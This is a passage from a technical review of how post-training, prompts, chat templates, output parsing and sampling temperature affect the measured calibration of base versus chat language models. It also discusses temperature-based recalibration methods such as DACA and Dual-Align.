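Zhang and colleagues conclude that examples first worsen calibration and then improve it, which fits the film reviews well. But on CB the error never returned to its starting level, and on news topics a single example removed most of the error. The low error on CB without examples also means little, because the model answered only half of those questions correctly. A single example raised its accuracy to 70% and its ECE to 0.31. Label bias could plausibly explain the rise in ECE, since one example can show only one of the three labels.

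The raw label probabilities show the effect of format separately. On news topics, the average probability of the chosen label rose from 0.21 without examples to 0.82 with one, and then only to 0.87 with eight. On CB, the average raw probability without examples was 31 points below accuracy, so an ECE computed from it could not be as low as 0.07. The ECEs must come from another quantity, perhaps the same probabilities rescaled to sum to 1 across the labels.

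Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the examples have to differ. They gave LLaMA (7B) either eight different labelled film reviews or one labelled review repeated eight times, so both prompts showed the format equally often. Accuracy was 95% and ECE 0.06 with the varied examples, while accuracy was 82% and ECE 0.11 with the repeated one. So a base model's calibration depends on which examples the researcher chooses, as well as on how many.

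On the film reviews, going from one example to eight halves the ECE, a drop of 0.08. That is nearly as large as the 0.10 difference between the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 (8B) on MMLU. The tasks differ, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale, but a base model's ECE clearly needs to be reported with the number of examples. When Zhang and colleagues averaged results over prompts with zero to eight examples, Vicuna, Alpaca and Llama 2 chat were all more accurate but less well calibrated than their base models.

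### Chat models with and without their template

Chat models bring a second difference, the template itself. Some of their overconfidence might appear only when the special tokens tell the model that it is writing as an assistant. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested this on MMLU by adding a third condition to the comparison of their six model pairs. They ran each base model on plain text, each chat model on exactly the same plain text, and each chat model in its template. The results for two pairs show how much the template's part can vary:

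| Model pair | ECE, base | ECE, chat without template | ECE, chat with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |

The template accounts for about half of the total rise for the Llama model and about 1% for the Qwen model. Over all six pairs, the ECE rose by an average of 13.1 percentage points when the weights changed and by another 2.7 when the template was added. Gemma 3 (4B) raises the first average considerably, since its ECE rose by 32 points. For Llama 3.1 (70B), the template added slightly more than the change of weights, though both amounts were under 3 points.

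The middle condition is the most useful part of this experiment because the base and chat models were given identical text. The chat model was still worse calibrated in every pair, and neither the template nor the wording of the prompt can explain that difference. The chat models without a template also had higher ECEs than their base models on the other three measures of confidence.

The 2.7 points are harder to interpret because the prompt's wording changed along with the template. The plain prompt introduces "a multiple-choice question (with answer)", while the templated prompt instructs the model to answer the question. Instructions can affect token probabilities substantially, so the template tokens may account for less than 2.7 points, or for more if the new wording helped.

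All three conditions were also zero-shot, so the experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues does not show whether five solved examples would narrow the gap in these newer models. The results of He and colleagues suggest that examples would help the base models more than the chat models, but the base models here had little room to improve because their ECEs were already low.

### The same answer in two different turns

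Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also showed each chat model a question with an answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn, and asked for its confidence in that answer. Moving the answer from the user's turn to the assistant's raised average confidence by 15.8 percentage points on P(True), 18.1 on stated percentages and 26.8 on verbal phrases. They call this "ownership bias" and also found it on maths problems, common misconceptions and an open-ended version of MMLU. In GPT-5.2, the one closed model they tested, the differences were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points.

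On MMLU, the researchers supplied all four options themselves, so the model was not recognising its own work, despite what the name suggests. They suggest that an answer's presence in the assistant's turn acts as evidence that the model had found it likely. However, one prompt used "your answer" and the other "the answer", so the experiment does not separate the effect of position from that of wording.

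Kim and Kang provide a rough check on how much real authorship matters. They gave chat models answers in a fixed position without saying who wrote them. On questions a model had got wrong, it stated 4.4 points more confidence in its own wrong answer than in another model's. That is much smaller than the effect of changing turns. The two effects were measured on different models and tasks, but most of the ownership effect seems likely to come from the answer's position and the wording.

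Base models have no turns, so whoever compares a chat model's judgement of an answer with a base model's has to decide where the chat model will see that answer. The average ECEs for the six pairs show how much depends on that decision:

| Model and position of the answer | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, plain text | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Chat, plain text | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
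| Chat, assistant's turn | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Chat, user's turn | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.24 |

For percentages, the average gap between base and chat models is 21.5 points when the answer is in the assistant's turn and 3.6 points when it is in the user's. For phrases, the chat models are better calibrated than the base models when the answer is in the user's turn. The size of the gap in stated confidence, and for phrases even its direction, therefore depends on which turn contains the answer, a detail that many papers would leave to an appendix. The better calibration does not show that the chat models became better at judging answers, because the ratings were far too high overall and almost any change that lowered them would have improved the ECE.

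### One answer after several prompts

Changing the prompt may also change the model's answer, which makes it hard to tell which change moved the confidence. Kim and Kang avoided this by holding the answers constant. They had five chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answer questions from four datasets and state a probability for each answer. They then put different text in front of each answer and recomputed only the token confidence, keeping the stated confidence and the verdict on correctness unchanged.

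Mean token confidence was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the full prompt that had produced it, which asks for a short guess and a probability. The models looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 model-dataset combinations with the bare question and overconfident in all 20 with the full prompt. Their average ECE was nearly the same, 0.309 and 0.308, even though the direction of the error changed. AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, so the prompt also changed which answers had higher confidence.

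The experiment compared token confidence with verbalized confidence. With only the bare question as the prompt, the gap between their ECEs averaged 0.304 in absolute value. Changing the prompt moved that gap by 0.287 on average, nearly as much. For AUROC, the gap was 0.145 and the shift was 0.189. The prompt change reversed which signal had the lower ECE in 8 of the 20 combinations.

Kim and Kang then built up the full prompt in steps to see which part mattered. With "Answer:" at the start of the assistant's turn, the mean token confidence was 0.185 after the question alone. Adding an instruction to give only a short guess, with no other words, raised it to 0.562. The rest of the output template raised it to 0.608, and the request for a probability barely changed it, to 0.612. Replacing "Answer:" with "Guess:" then raised it to 0.732. The size of each effect would differ somewhat if the steps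 were in another order, but the instruction to be brief accounted for most of the total increase. Moving "Answer:" from the user's turn to the assistant's had little effect.

This looks like the same format uncertainty seen in base models, but in chat models that write out their answers. Asked the earlier question about thiazides, a chat model might begin "Thiazide diuretics most commonly cause", which leaves little probability for a reply that begins with "hyponatraemia". An instruction to give only the answer rules out the longer opening. If the probability lost to such openings varies between questions, that would also explain the change in AUROC. In multiple-choice tests, where even the simpler prompt asked for a single letter, changing the prompt changed the ECE gap by less than 0.06 for four of the five models. Comparisons of answer letters, such as OpenAI's, are therefore less affected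 by this problem than comparisons of written-out answers.

Each model answered the questions under both the full prompt and the brief instruction alone. When scored after the full prompt, the answers generated under it scored 0.187 higher on average than those generated under the brief instruction. After the bare question, the two sets scored about the same. A model that picks its most probable continuation gives answers that score well in the context where it picked them. This complicates the method of Tan and colleagues, who used a base model to score its chat version's answers. The base model's lower confidence in those answers may partly reflect that it had not picked them, and not only better calibration.

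The base versions of the five models were less sensitive to the prompt. The average shift was 0.140 in ECE and 0.137 in AUROC, and only 11 of the 20 combinations showed a clear shift in ECE and 12 in AUROC. The fuller prompt raised the AUROC in 9 of the 20, versus all 20 for the chat versions. The base results are based on fewer answers because many outputs did not follow the requested format. Three of the base models also had no chat template, which made their prompts more alike. Even so, the token confidence of chat models seems to depend more on the prompt, so testing with a single prompt is less reliable for them than for base models.

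Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, reached a similar conclusion by rewording the question. They drew 12 sampled answers per question from the base and chat versions of Llama 2 (7B), and used the spread of meanings among the answers as a measure of uncertainty. Either all 12 samples came from one wording, or two came from each of six paraphrases. This is how well the measure separated right answers from wrong ones:

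| Questions | Model | AUROC, one wording | AUROC, six wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Base | 87.5 | 88.1 |
| TriviaQA | Chat | 79.2 | 83.6 |
| Natural Questions | Base | 77.8 | 77.9 |
| Natural Questions | Chat | 68.1 | 73.1 |

Spreading the samples over paraphrases of each question removed nearly half of the base model's advantage on TriviaQA and about half on Natural Questions. Rewording the questions cannot account for the rest of the gap. Cox and colleagues take the reduction as evidence that post-training makes a model fit the wording of a question more closely than its meaning. The result comes from one small, old model pair and concerns AUROC, not overconfidence.

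### Identical prompts or each model's best prompt

Researchers commonly define a fair comparison in one of two ways. Some give both models exactly the same text, so that only the weights differ. Others give each model the prompt that suits it, on the grounds that nobody uses a base model without examples or a chat model without its template.

Giving both models identical text is the better choice for a claim about what training did, but the same text can set them different tasks. After a bare question, the base model may divide its probability between answer letters and other continuations, and plain text without a template is unlike most of the conversations on which the developer trained the chat model. A shared prompt could therefore handicap either model. Researchers can address this by using several shared prompts, some natural for a base model and some for a chat model, and reporting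 the spread of results as well as the average.

Prompts suited to each model are better for a claim about what users will encounter, but the researcher has to define which prompt is best. On CB, LLaMA (30B) had its highest accuracy, 83%, with three examples, and its lowest ECE with none, when it got half the questions wrong. Choosing by ECE alone would therefore select a prompt that is too inaccurate to be useful. In a search over many prompts, some will also have a low ECE by chance. The researcher should therefore choose prompts using questions separate from the test questions, try the same number of prompts for each model, and state in advance how much weight accuracy gets.

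Reporting both comparisons shows how much of the gap belongs to the prompt. Write $E(m, p)$ for the ECE of model $m$ with prompt $p$, and let $p_b$ and $p_c$ be the usual prompts for the base and chat models. Then

$$E(\text{chat}, p_c) - E(\text{base}, p_b) = \bigl[E(\text{chat}, p_b) - E(\text{base}, p_b)\bigr] + \bigl[E(\text{chat}, p_c) - E(\text{chat}, p_b)\bigr].$$

The first bracket holds the prompt constant and the second holds the weights constant. For the letter probabilities of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the first is 13.1 points and the second is 2.7, so most of the gap remains when both models receive identical text. A study that used only the usual prompts would have reported the whole 15.8 points and could not have separated the effect of the weights from that of the prompt.

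The division could come out differently if the base model were moved to the chat prompt first. Checking this requires $E(\text{base}, p_c)$, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not measure. This quantity is awkward because a base model may have learned little about a template's special tokens. Writing "User:" and "Assistant:" in plain text for both models would be a workable substitute. Running the six pairs with and without these labels, and with and without five solved examples, would need no new training and would supply the few-shot results that the three-way experiment lacks.

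## Answers that do not follow the format

Even with a suitable prompt, a model may not answer in the requested format. The researcher then has to decide what answer and confidence the output contains, and what to do if it contains neither. Base and chat models tend to depart from the format in different ways, so a single rule for reading outputs can treat them unequally.

### From raw output to a scored answer

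The method that needs the least compute takes the most probable option letter as the answer. It generates no text and returns a letter for every question, even if the model would have written something other than a letter.

In pattern matching, the model writes an answer and a program searches it for a label or phrase. Kim and Kang's parser takes the text after "Guess:" as the answer and the number after "Probability:" as the confidence. If the "Probability:" label is missing, it takes the first number between 0 and 1 in the output. If it finds no answer or no number, it drops the row. When Kim and Kang asked for percentages, they also tried accepting only outputs that contained the "Probability:" label. That rule removed about three quarters of the readable rows from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which often omits the label, and at most 1% from each of the other chat models. The parse rate, the share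 of outputs from which a program can read an answer and a confidence, therefore depends on the parser as well as the model.

The third method uses another model to decide which option the text chose, which is a separate decision from how strictly to mark that answer. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) checked several graders against hand-labelled replies to opinion survey questions. String matching found the right option for 55% of replies. A 7-billion-parameter model was right for 35% with no examples and 72% with four, and fine-tuning it on about 1,000 labelled replies raised that to 99%.

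Those replies all came from chat models. In a follow-up by partly the same team, *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) warn that their fine-tuned grader may do worse on models with a very different response style. Base models often have such a style, so a grader's accuracy on chat replies is weak evidence that it is equally accurate on base model output.

### How base and chat models go wrong

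A base model asked for a guess and a probability may give the guess and then invent another question in the same layout, or it may add more instructions to the list. The response then lacks a probability, even if it includes a guess. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a study of forecasting, avoided this problem by changing the task. Its main experiments use a structured format with five quantiles, which base models do not reliably produce, so its base-chat comparison has both models continue a series of numbers instead. The result of that comparison may not hold for the structured format.

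Chat models more often fail by being conversational. They open with "Sure!", explain before answering, or refuse. Llama 2 chat (7B) refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways that conversational answers cause errors when the answer is read from the first token. The first token may not be an option letter, as in "I believe the answer is A", or it may be a word mistaken for one, as in "A possible answer could be C", which would be read as choosing A.

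When OpenAI tested whether post-training had changed GPT-4's exam results, it compared the base and post-trained versions only on multiple-choice questions. For free-response questions, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* says that "it is difficult to compare the base and RLHF models on an even footing". OpenAI had presented these questions as simple instructions, which probably favoured the version trained to follow instructions. The remark concerns exam scores, but the same difficulty arises for the calibration of any answer the models have to write out.

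### When the first token and the written answer disagree

Wang, Ma and colleagues measured how often the most probable first letter differed from the option the model then chose in writing. They told six chat models to give only a single letter and asked each MMLU question ten times with the options in different orders. *Look at the Text* added Gemma 7B. Five of the seven models show the range:

| Chat model | First letter differs from written answer | Accuracy, first letter | Accuracy, written answer |
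|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |
| Mistral v0.2 (7B) | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Gemma (7B) | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |

On the opinion survey, where refusals are common, the mismatch for Llama 2 (7B) reached 66.2%. The problem is hard to detect from accuracy. For the same model on MMLU, the two methods differ by only 6 points in accuracy, yet on half the questions the letter probability belongs to an answer the model did not give. A calibration score computed from those letters is therefore a poor measure of the calibration of the answers a user would read.

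Part of the mismatch arose because Llama 2 began its replies with a space token and Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:". When Wang and colleagues instead read Llama's second token and Gemma's third, the letters were slightly more stable under changes to the question, but still less stable than the written answers.

All of these models are from 2023 or early 2024, and newer ones may behave better on a plain multiple-choice question. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, had three Qwen3 chat models of 4 to 14 billion parameters answer 240 reading questions from short notes. The most probable letter matched the written answer whenever that answer could be parsed. This small check on one model family suggests that mismatch rates from 2024 are a poor guide to current models.

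The problem came back when the prompt contained a second task. Guo and colleagues quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and asked how many of 100 readers would get it right, allowing only 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 as replies. On 118 of 120 prompts, the most probable first token from Qwen3-4B was an answer letter, because the model answered the quoted question before making its forecast. Deleting the quoted instruction stopped this in all three Qwen3 models. A request for confidence in a quoted answer can have the same structure, so the check is still needed with newer models.

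First-token probabilities are even harder to interpret when the model writes an explanation. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) examined Gemma 4 (31B) on school maths problems. The chat version gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995, while the base version spread its probability more widely. Forcing the base model to start with its 20th most likely token instead of its most likely one lowered accuracy from 70% to 55%. The chat model's accuracy hardly depended on the first token. Its 0.995 reflected a strong tendency to start replies in one particular way. Reading that number as confidence in the solution would have made post-training look like a source of overconfidence.

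### Probability outside the permitted options

Renormalizing means dividing each option letter's probability by $m$, the total probability of the option letters, to remove the uncertainty about format. Suppose one model gives the letters 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.0006, 0.0002, 0.0001 and 0.0001. After renormalizing, both have 60% confidence in A. But the second model has 99.9% of its probability elsewhere, perhaps on the first word of a refusal, so only one in a thousand of its replies will begin with an option letter. Without renormalizing, it would seem to have almost no confidence in any option, which describes its knowledge no better than the 60% does.

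Guo and colleagues found that renormalized confidence can be either useful or uninformative when a model almost never starts with a permitted token. They tested the default version of P(True) in lm-polygraph, an open-source library of uncertainty measures, on 500 MMLU and 500 TriviaQA questions. The combined probability of "True" and "False" had a median below one in ten million for each of the three Qwen3 models, which were about to write an answer letter or an option label instead. The raw probability of "True" ranked the answers no better than chance, with average AUROCs of 0.50 on MMLU and 0.47 on TriviaQA. Renormalizing "True" against "False" raised these averages to 0.66 and 0.86. In the 100-readers task, however, the renormalized forecasts did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.49.

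A low $m$ is therefore a reason to check the measure against correct and incorrect answers, and a comparison of base and chat models should report $m$ for both. Even among chat models, $m$ can vary widely. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study in which models choose a number from a range, computed the probability of a valid reply directly. With a range of 30, this probability ran from 0.002 to nearly 1 across most of the instruction-tuned models and prompts, and was below 0.0001 for one model.

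### Different wordings of the same answer

Some of the missing probability may belong to correct answers worded differently from the listed options. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) give the example of someone who wants to submerge himself in water and can choose a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup or a puddle. A language model might favour "bathtub", which is sensible but not on the list. This leaves less probability for "whirlpool bath", so "puddle" can be the most probable listed option even though the model favours a sensible answer.

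Their remedy divides an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral prompt $x_0$, such as "the answer is:",

$$s(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_0)},$$

so that a rare phrase no longer loses merely because it is rare. For the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA, the source of the bath question, from 61% to 67%. The ratio can exceed one, however, so it can help choose an answer but cannot serve as the confidence in it.

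Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, work out when competition from other wordings could change the chosen answer. It cannot do so when the missing probability, $1 - m$, is smaller than the first option's lead over the second. For example, if "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 is left for everything else. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", "puddle" would reach only 0.45, still less than "whirlpool bath".

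Calibration is more sensitive because it depends on the probability as well as the choice. In the same example, the model's total probability for a bath, across all wordings, could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.65. Renormalizing gives 0.61, which assumes that the missing probability divides between the options in the same proportions as the rest.

Post-training could change this competition without changing the total probability a model gives each answer. Suppose the thiazide question is asked without its options, and a base model gives "hyponatraemia" a probability of 0.35 and "low sodium" 0.25, while its chat version, whose wording is more uniform, gives them 0.57 and 0.03. Both models give the right answer a total of 0.60, but a researcher who scores only the word "hyponatraemia" will record a 22-point rise in confidence. Having the models answer with option letters largely avoids this problem.

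Listing the options in the prompt also reduces the probability that goes to other wordings, though it works better for some models than others. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that with the options listed and two solved examples, other wordings could have changed the choice of instruction-tuned models on at most 5% of questions. For some models trained only to predict the next token, including OPT (30B) and a smaller GPT-3, listing the options raised their total probability but substantially lowered accuracy. These models are old, but the result is a reason not to choose a shared prompt only because it produces readable answers.

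### What dropping unreadable answers does

When models write out an answer and a confidence, the differences in parse rate can be enormous. Kim and Kang put the same 3,972 questions to the base and chat versions of five models. The last column of the table shows what could be true of each base model's accuracy on all the questions if 70% of its readable answers were right, a figure chosen for illustration:

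| Model | Rows kept, chat | Rows kept, base | Possible accuracy of the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 100% | 15.8% | 11% to 95% |
| Mistral v0.3 (7B) | 98.1% | 36.9% | 26% to 89% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 100% | 93.0% | 65% to 72% |
| Qwen3.5 (9B) | 98.8% | 97.1% | 68% to 71% |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 96.6% | 11.9% | 8% to 96% |

The bounds come from assuming the worst and then the best about the missing answers. If the researcher keeps a share $r$ of the rows and finds accuracy $a$ among them, accuracy $A$ on all the questions must satisfy

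$$ra \le A \le ra + (1 - r).$$

For Llama 3, $r$ is 0.158 and $a$ is 0.7, so the readable correct answers make up 11% of all the questions. The model's accuracy on all the questions could therefore be anywhere from 11%, if it would have been wrong on all the others, to 95%, if it would have been right on them. Neither extreme is likely, but the kept rows cannot narrow the range. For the two Qwen models, the loss of rows hardly matters. These were also the only base models with a chat template, which may have helped them follow the format.

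The dropped rows do not seem to be random, so ignoring them may not be safe. Ministral had the lowest parse rate of any chat model on any dataset, 90% on TruthfulQA, where its long answers often reached the 32-token limit before it stated a probability. Questions that invite long answers were therefore more likely to be dropped. Llama 2's refusals also removed all the questions in one subject.

Such losses can produce a difference in calibration where none exists. Suppose a base model and a chat model both state 80% confidence in every answer. Each would be right on 90% of 500 easy questions and 50% of 500 hard ones, so both are right on 70% overall and overconfident by 10 points. The chat model always follows the format, but the base model follows it on only 30% of the easy questions and 10% of the hard ones. That leaves 150 easy answers, of which 135 are right, and 50 hard answers, of which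 25 are right, for an accuracy of 80%. The base model now looks perfectly calibrated and the chat model overconfident. If the base model had instead lost more of the easy questions, it would have looked more overconfident than the chat model.

Dropped rows cannot explain the GPT-4 plots or the letter-probability results for the six open pairs, because reading the first token's probabilities gives a score for every question. Dropped rows are a serious concern when comparing written answers and stated confidence, because a base model may be scored on only a small and unusual subset of the questions.

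### What each remedy leaves behind

*Constrained decoding* prevents unreadable answers by setting the probability of every token that would break the format to zero and rescaling the others. For a single option letter, this is the same as renormalizing and hides the same things. For longer answers, rescaling at every step can also distort the relative probabilities of the answers. Suppose the permitted answers are "low sodium" and "high potassium", and the model gives "low" a probability of 0.3 and "high" 0.2. After "low", "sodium" has a probability of only 0.1, because "blood pressure" is a more likely continuation. After "high", "potassium" has a probability of 0.9. The complete answers therefore have probabilities of 0.03 and 0.18, so "low sodium" should get 14% of the total. Constrained decoding gives it 60%, because it rescales the probabilities of the first word before taking the second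 into account.

Scoring a fixed set of complete answers avoids that distortion. An answer stem, a few words placed at the start of the reply, can also make the permitted answers more probable. In the 100-readers task, Guo and colleagues started the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about". The median probability of the permitted numbers rose from almost zero to 0.999 for Qwen3-4B, and from below 0.5 to above 0.5 for all nine chat models they tested. The average AUROC of the Qwen3 forecasts rose from 0.49 to 0.62. OpenAI used a similar stem on some of GPT-4's exams, sampling the letter after the words "The answer is therefore" and an opening bracket.

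A stem helps in comparing base and chat models because the researcher can give both exactly the same words. It still needs checking, since Mistral-7B-Instruct, the model with a probability below 0.0001 in the number study, had been given one. A stem also overrides refusals and hedges, so it measures which option a model would choose if forced to choose. It also requires token probabilities, which *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, could not obtain for several closed models, including Claude 3.5 and Gemini Flash 2.0.

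Researchers can also keep the unreadable rows and count them as errors. Accuracy then becomes the lower bound, $ra$, which is a reasonable measure of how often a user gets a usable right answer. As a measure of knowledge, however, it penalizes base models for their formatting. To compute calibration, researchers must also assign a confidence to each unreadable row. If they assign zero, the row counts as perfectly calibrated because it is a wrong answer with zero confidence. A model with an ECE of 0.30 on its readable answers and a parse rate of 15.8% would then have an overall ECE of about 0.05, provided none of the readable answers also had a confidence near zero.

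Restricting the test to questions that both models answered in a readable format at least compares them on the same questions. In the example with 1,000 questions, both models would be right on 80% of the shared 200 and would look equally well calibrated. The comparison would correctly show no difference between them, but it would not show that both are overconfident by 10 points on the full set. It could also miss an effect of post-training that appears mainly on hard questions, because the base model's formatting removed those questions. With Llama 3's parse rate, the shared set could contain at most 15.8% of the original questions.

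## Sampling temperature and reasoning before the answer

A base model and its chat version can run under different settings even when they receive the same prompt and answer in the same readable format. Chat models often have a default sampling temperature below 1, and many now reason in writing before they answer. Researchers often sample base models at temperature 1 and have them answer immediately. Either difference can change the measured confidence even if the model's weights stay the same.

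### What temperature changes

A language model computes a number called a logit for each possible next token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The temperature $\tau$ divides the logits before that step. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $p_i$ is its probability at temperature 1, then

$$p_i(\tau) = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}} = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}.$$

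Suppose a model gives the four option letters probabilities of 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10. At temperature 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the formula squares the probabilities to 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and the top letter gets 0.49/0.52, or about 0.94. At temperature 2 the formula takes square roots, and the top letter gets about 0.47. Temperature doesn't change the order of the letters, so the top letter is right equally often at every temperature.

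Temperature affects some confidence signals and not others:

| Signal | Effect of the sampling temperature |
|---|---|
| Letter probability, read at temperature 1 | None |
| P(True) for a fixed answer, read at temperature 1 | None |
| Token confidence in a written-out answer, read at temperature 1 | None for a fixed text, but a lower temperature makes the model write more probable texts |
| Sampled confidence | Changes directly |
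| Stated percentage | The model may write a different number |
| Assertive wording | The model may write a different sentence |

Some inference software can return probabilities after applying the temperature, so a researcher who assumes they are at temperature 1 needs to check.

Sampling two models at different temperatures can create a false gap in calibration when confidence is measured by how often the samples agree. If post-training changed nothing, the base and chat models might both give the four answer letters probabilities of 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10 on every question, with the top letter right 70% of the time. If a researcher samples the base model at temperature 1, about 70% of its samples agree on the top letter, which matches its accuracy, so it looks perfectly calibrated. If she samples the chat model at a default of 0.7, about 84% agree, and it looks overconfident by 14 points.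 At temperature 0, all its samples for a question would be identical, so its sampled confidence would be 100% on every question.

Temperature doesn't change the order of tokens by probability, but with written-out answers it can change which answer most samples give, because one answer can be worded in several ways. Suppose a model answers the thiazide question with "hyponatraemia" (0.30), "low sodium" (0.30) or "hyperkalaemia" (0.40), each treated as a single token. At temperature 1, 60% of samples are right. The share falls to 53% at 0.5 and 39% at 0.25, because lower temperatures favour the most probable wording, which here is the wrong answer.

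### One number that repaired an early chat model

If chat models were only base models run at a low temperature, raising the temperature would restore their calibration. Kadavath and colleagues tried this in 2022 on models trained with RLHF. The models' probabilities for the answer letters looked badly miscalibrated, but dividing the logits by 2.5 in every evaluation made them fairly well calibrated on several multiple-choice tests. At that temperature, a letter with a probability of 0.97 drops to 0.68 if the other three have 0.01 each. They cautioned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could fix. In 2023, He and colleagues used 2.5 as a baseline alongside temperatures they fitted on five examples per task.

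It is possible to say which kind of preference tuning would act exactly like a lower temperature. The best model under the RLHF objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. If the reward happened to be $r = \alpha \ln \pi_0(y \mid x)$, so that it only favoured what the starting model already found likely, the result would be

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)^{1 + \alpha/\beta},$$

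which is the starting model at temperature $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. Call this *sharpening*. It leaves the order of the answers alone, so it raises confidence and cannot raise the accuracy of the top answer. A reward that carries its own information about the answers will also reorder them.

Real chat models rank some answers differently from their base models. In the MMLU tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the chat version of Gemma 3 (4B) was 9 percentage points more accurate than its base model. The top-ranked letter must therefore have changed on at least 9% of the questions, because of the new weights or the new prompt. Sharpening alone cannot describe the difference between the two models, though it could still describe the change on most questions.

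### Fitting the chat model's temperature to its base model

Finding the right temperature normally takes questions with known answers. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, avoid the need for labels by using the base model as the standard. If $p_i(x)$ is the base model's probability for option $i$ and $q_i(x, \tau)$ is the chat model's at temperature $\tau$, the obvious method is to choose the temperature that brings the two distributions closest on average:

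$$\tau^{*} = \arg\min_{\tau > 0}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_i p_i(x) \ln \frac{p_i(x)}{q_i(x,\tau)}\right].$$

Suppose that on a question with two options, the base model gives A a probability of 0.7 and the chat model gives it 0.9. A temperature of about 2.6 lowers the chat model's probability to 0.7, to match the base model. Now suppose the chat model gives B 0.9 instead. The base model gives B only 0.3, but raising the temperature can lower the chat model's probability only toward 0.5, which it would reach at an infinite temperature. All the questions share one temperature, so the disagreements raise it and leave the chat model underconfident on the rest. When Luo and colleagues fitted a temperature for Yi-1.5-9B-Chat on disagreements alone, it kept rising.

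They state more generally that the best temperature is infinite whenever the base model gives the chat model's choice a probability below $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of options. That holds for two options, but with four, disagreement can raise the best temperature without making it infinite. For example, if the base model gives A 0.79 and B 0.19, and the chat model gives B slightly more probability than A and almost none to C and D, a finite temperature fits best, because the even split produced by an infinite temperature would be further from the base model.

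Disagreements cause a second problem that better fitting would not solve, because the base model's confidence refers to its own answer. A perfectly calibrated base model that is right on 63% of questions has an average confidence of 63%. If its chat version is right on 69%, as with Llama 3.1 (8B) on MMLU, copying the base model's average confidence leaves the chat model underconfident by 6 points.

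The remedy, called Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA), is to fit the temperature only on questions where both models choose the same option. For four chat models on MMLU, with a separate temperature for each subject, DACA reduced the average ECE from 0.13–0.24 to 0.08–0.09. Temperatures fitted with labels did about equally well, but they were fitted on only small validation sets. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that DACA needs the reference model only for fitting, whereas methods like that of Tan and colleagues have to run it on every new question.

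In a follow-up, *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), partly the same team, studied how agreements and disagreements differ inside the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 (8B). They converted the activations at every layer into probabilities for the option letters. When the two models chose the same letter, their probabilities stayed close from layer to layer and the chat model mainly ended up more confident, which looks like sharpening. When they chose different letters, the early layers still matched but the probabilities diverged sharply at one layer in the middle, which looks like reordering.

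Their method, Dual-Align, uses both kinds of question. It matches final probabilities as before, and it also matches how evenly the support for the chosen answer is spread over the layers after the split, giving this second term more weight where the two models diverge more sharply. It still produces a single temperature. These are the ECEs on MMLU:

| Chat model | Unadjusted | DACA | Dual-Align | Fitted with labels |
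|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5 (14B) | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.238 | 0.168 | 0.052 | 0.052 |

Dual-Align's scores are better supported than the paper's explanation for them. The paper argues that locating the layer of greatest divergence separately for each question is critical. But always starting three quarters of the way up the network gave an ECE of 0.028 for the Llama model, compared with 0.024 for the full method in the same experiment, and their uncertainty ranges overlap.

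### What a successful repair says about the cause

The last column of the table shows that fitting a single parameter on labeled data removed between 78% and 86% of the chat models' ECE. Most of their measured error on these multiple-choice questions is therefore an error of scale, and their letter probabilities still contain usable information about correctness.

Another result in the 2025 paper fits sharpening. Luo and colleagues tested three versions of a Llama 3.1 (8B) model, released after successive stages of post-training, on medical exam questions. The three versions had Brier scores of 0.24, 0.28 and 0.28 before DACA, and all scored 0.21 afterwards. If the later stages had greatly changed the order of the answers, a temperature could hardly have made the three scores equal, although losses and gains on different questions might have cancelled out.

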